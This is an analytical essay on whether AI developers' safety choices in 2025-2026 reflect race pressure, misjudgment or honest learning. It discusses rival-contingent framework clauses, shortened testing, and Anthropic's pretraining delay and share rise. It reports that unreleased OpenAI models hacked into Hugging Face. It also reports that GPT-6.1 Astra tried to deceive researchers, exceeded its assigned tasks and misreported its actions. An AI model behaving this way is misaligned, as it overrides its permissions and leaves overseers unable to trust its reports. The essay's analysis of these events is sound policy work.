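In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

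The clause could apply even without a race, though it looks like a concession to one. In the earlier example, a developer with no rivals holds back a model that carries a 5% risk. Suppose criminals can already use an equally dangerous model from another company, so releasing a second one adds only one percentage point to the total risk. The expected loss from releasing falls from 5 to 1, below the gain of 2, and the developer releases for ordinary profit. The clause shows that OpenAI had thought about careless competitors, but not that it feared losing to them.

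Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures it described might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework, published the same month, based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a Meta model could fall below the threshold if a rival had an equally capable one. xAI also published a draft that month and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. The missed deadline may mean only that the document was a low priority, which could be true whether the company was racing, misjudging the risk or busy.

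Companies wrote these clauses before they needed them, and the audits cover what they did with their rules later. Zhu found that 75% of changes weakened or removed a commitment. That is hard to explain if developers were only responding to mixed evidence, because they should then have tightened their rules about as often as they loosened them. Even if a fifth of the changes that Zhu counted as weakenings were neutral, weakenings would still make up 60% of the total.

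But honest learning could also produce mostly weaker rules. This would happen if the people who wrote the first policies all promised too much because they didn't know how hard their promises would be to keep, as Karnofsky believes happened at Anthropic. Racing and misjudgment also predict weaker rules, so the audit can't distinguish between these explanations. The vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found doesn't help either, because it would let a developer read the evidence hopefully or deliberately decide to race without amending its policy.

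### Shorter safety tests in 2025

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test the safety of its latest models, compared with the six months testers had before GPT-4's release in 2023. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had found more efficient ways to test, including automation.

A company that understood the risk and feared its rivals might well decide to test less. But shorter testing also gives the company less evidence. If a danger takes two months of testing to find, executives who see clean results after a week may sincerely believe there is nothing to find. Race incentives would then have lowered their estimate of the risk without any motivated reasoning. The report fits that sequence, but it relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI's explanation could be partly true. Automated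 tests do save time, although they mostly find problems that somebody has already thought to look for.

### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is harder to explain with either diagnosis. In July, unreleased models OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

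On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this two weeks later. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. The company launched GPT-6 Astra the same month, with stronger safeguards.

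Just before the launch, OpenAI itself announced that its model had crossed a threshold. A company would be expected to resist admitting this if a coming launch distorted its judgment. But the admission did not oblige OpenAI to stop, because its rules allowed release once the safeguards were strong enough. Any pressure would therefore have affected its judgment of the safeguards instead. The episode is modest evidence against the idea that launch pressure leads companies to deny crossing a threshold, but it doesn't show much about whether OpenAI judged the remaining risk correctly.

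At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its permissions and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

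This is one of the clearest cases of a developer holding back a nearly finished model while its rivals were close. Staff got bad news near a launch and acted on it. But for three reasons it doesn't prove that OpenAI's judgment is sound or that competitive pressure is weak.

First, the evidence was unusually clear. Bias is most likely when evidence is ambiguous, and this model did worse than its predecessor on the same two tests. Second, OpenAI gave up relatively little. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation, so it lost only an upgrade. Suppose the upgrade would have brought in 1 and saved another 1 in losses to rivals. A 3% chance of a disaster costing 100 is an expected loss of 3, which outweighs that gain of 2, though the same company would accept the risk for a product worth 8. Third, customers don't want a model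 that ignores its instructions and lies about what it did, so a company that cared only about sales might have cancelled it too.

### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed their most powerful models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted their companies to stop training new models. The companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use.

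Some employees feared that their executives would choose profits over safety, which assumes that the executives understood the danger. Others said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which is a complaint about poor judgment. Even the fear about profits isn't specifically about the race, because a company with no competitors would also be tempted to put profits first.

Employees see evidence that outsiders don't, so their fears deserve attention. But people who talk to a reporter are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, and a source can't know what a chief executive is thinking. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

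### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Six days later, on 30 November, Amodei announced several kinds of restraint. The best known was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights better. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

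Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which automatically block dangerous requests. It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on both steps. Anthropic planned to try waiting two weeks before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones.

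Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. That is only about 5–7% of the six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues. If Anthropic kept up the two-week wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would, by the same model's estimate, delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

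Both men could be right, because a delay can reduce a company's commercial lead without much affecting when dangerous AI arrives. That would be a bad trade for the public.

The release pause is better evidence about judgment under pressure than the training delay. Anthropic decided on the delay before training began, when such a decision is supposed to be easiest. The pause pushed back launches that were already planned, because Anthropic found its own filters inadequate, which is the kind of finding a company under pressure would be expected to suppress.

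Whether these steps are evidence against the racing diagnosis depends on how strong race incentives were at the time. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader suggested that Anthropic had less to fear than before, because American companies had made it harder for Chinese developers to train on their models' outputs and OpenAI had also had to slow down that autumn. If so, R had fallen, and the racing diagnosis predicts greater caution. That caution would also fit an assurance game, in which a developer holds back once it sees a rival doing so. But Amodei didn't give either reason, and his description of companies as a few months apart suggests that he still saw a close race.

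Another reader asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend the time and computing power on later stages of training anyway. A third thought an employee would expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't settle this, although METR and the other evaluators Anthropic has let into the company might be able to. The transfer of staff looks harder to fake. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

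Anthropic also had something to gain from looking careful. Voters had just shown their hostility to AI in the midterm elections, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't. At other times, he thinks, circumstances force its decisions in ways that are hard to see from outside.

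OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while insisting it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. A company that knows the danger and feels trapped in a race should want limits on everyone, but so might a company that expects the limits to come late or not affect its own plans.

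### What the rise in Anthropic's shares implies

Anthropic's shares rose after the announcement, although it should have been bad news for shareholders if holding back is expensive. The shares opened about 7% higher, according to Nolan, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that they finished the day up 15.86%, while the Nasdaq index rose 1.45%. The increase added $190 billion to the company's value and took it to $1.42 trillion, according to 정 (2026) in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*.

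The rise in Anthropic's shares is not clear evidence that investors reward caution or that companies exaggerate R, because other news came out at the same time. Reuters reported that day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about the security of encryption, after a weekend of rumors that it had made a breakthrough. In *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, Tangermann (2026) attributes the rise mainly to the rumors. The shares had also gained 10.98% on the previous trading day, before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). 정 mentions both greater trust in the company and bargain hunting, since the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before.

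The delay could have been costly without visibly affecting Anthropic's share price. Before the rise, Anthropic was worth about $1.23 trillion. In the earlier example, the prospect of losing $6 billion by falling behind was enough to make a developer release a model it knew was too dangerous. A loss of that size would be about 0.5% of Anthropic's value, too small to detect in a share price that had just moved by 11% and 16% on successive trading days.

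Rivals' share prices are also hard to interpret. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.4% that day, possibly because investors expected Google to benefit from Anthropic's delay. But Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic, and many other AI stocks rose too.

Even if nothing else had affected the share price, its movement would reflect only how investors judged this particular delay. They might accept a six-week delay before pretraining but still sell shares in a company that kept a finished model off the market for a year. They may also have taken the announcement as a sign that the next model would be powerful enough to need the precautions. The share rise weakens the claim that any public act of restraint will immediately sink a company's stock, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic would lose by a pause long enough to matter.

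### Scoring the episodes

The table rates each episode by how much it should sway someone who started out undecided. Actions that required a sacrifice count for more than words, and an episode supported only by public statements or unnamed sources is rated weak at most, because companies gain from blaming their rivals.

| Episode | Test it bears on | Diagnosis it favors | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
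| **Anthropic revises its tests and thresholds, October 2024** | Whether rules follow the evidence | Learning | Weak, because most of the changes made the rule easier to meet |
| **Anthropic narrows its security standard, May 2025** | Whether judgments shift when a requirement comes due | Misjudgment | Weak, because its argument may be right |
| **Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February 2026** | Whether it still wants the same rule for everyone | Racing | Moderate, because it kept the standard and withdrew only the promise to meet it alone |
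| **OpenAI, Google and Meta make their rules depend on rivals, 2025** | Whether restraint depends on what rivals do | Racing | Weak, because a rival's release can also reduce the risk that a second model adds |
| **Most changes to published frameworks weaken them, 2023–2026** | Whether revisions go both ways | Racing or misjudgment over learning | Weak to moderate, because the first rules may have promised too much |
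| **OpenAI reportedly shortens its tests, 2025** | What changes as a launch gets close | Racing that also lowers estimates of risk | Weak |
| **OpenAI declares Astra "Critical" and releases it, September 2026** | Whether a company admits an unwelcome result | Counts against simple denial | Weak to moderate, because the admission didn't force it to stop |
| **OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026** | Whether bad news stops a launch | Counts against both misjudgment and racing | Moderate, but only for clear evidence and a cheap delay |
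| **Employees voice fears to Axios, November 2026** | What insiders believe in private | Misjudgment and the pursuit of profit | Weak |
| **Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026** | Whether it holds back without a law or a clear lead | Counts against very strong race incentives | Weak, because the effect is small and its lead may have grown |
| **Anthropic pauses releases, November 2026** | Whether it admits near a launch that its safeguards fall short | Counts against misjudgment | Moderate, if the pause proves as real as Amodei described it |
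| **Anthropic's shares rise, 30 November 2026** | How much a company loses by holding back | None | Almost none, because of the encryption rumors |
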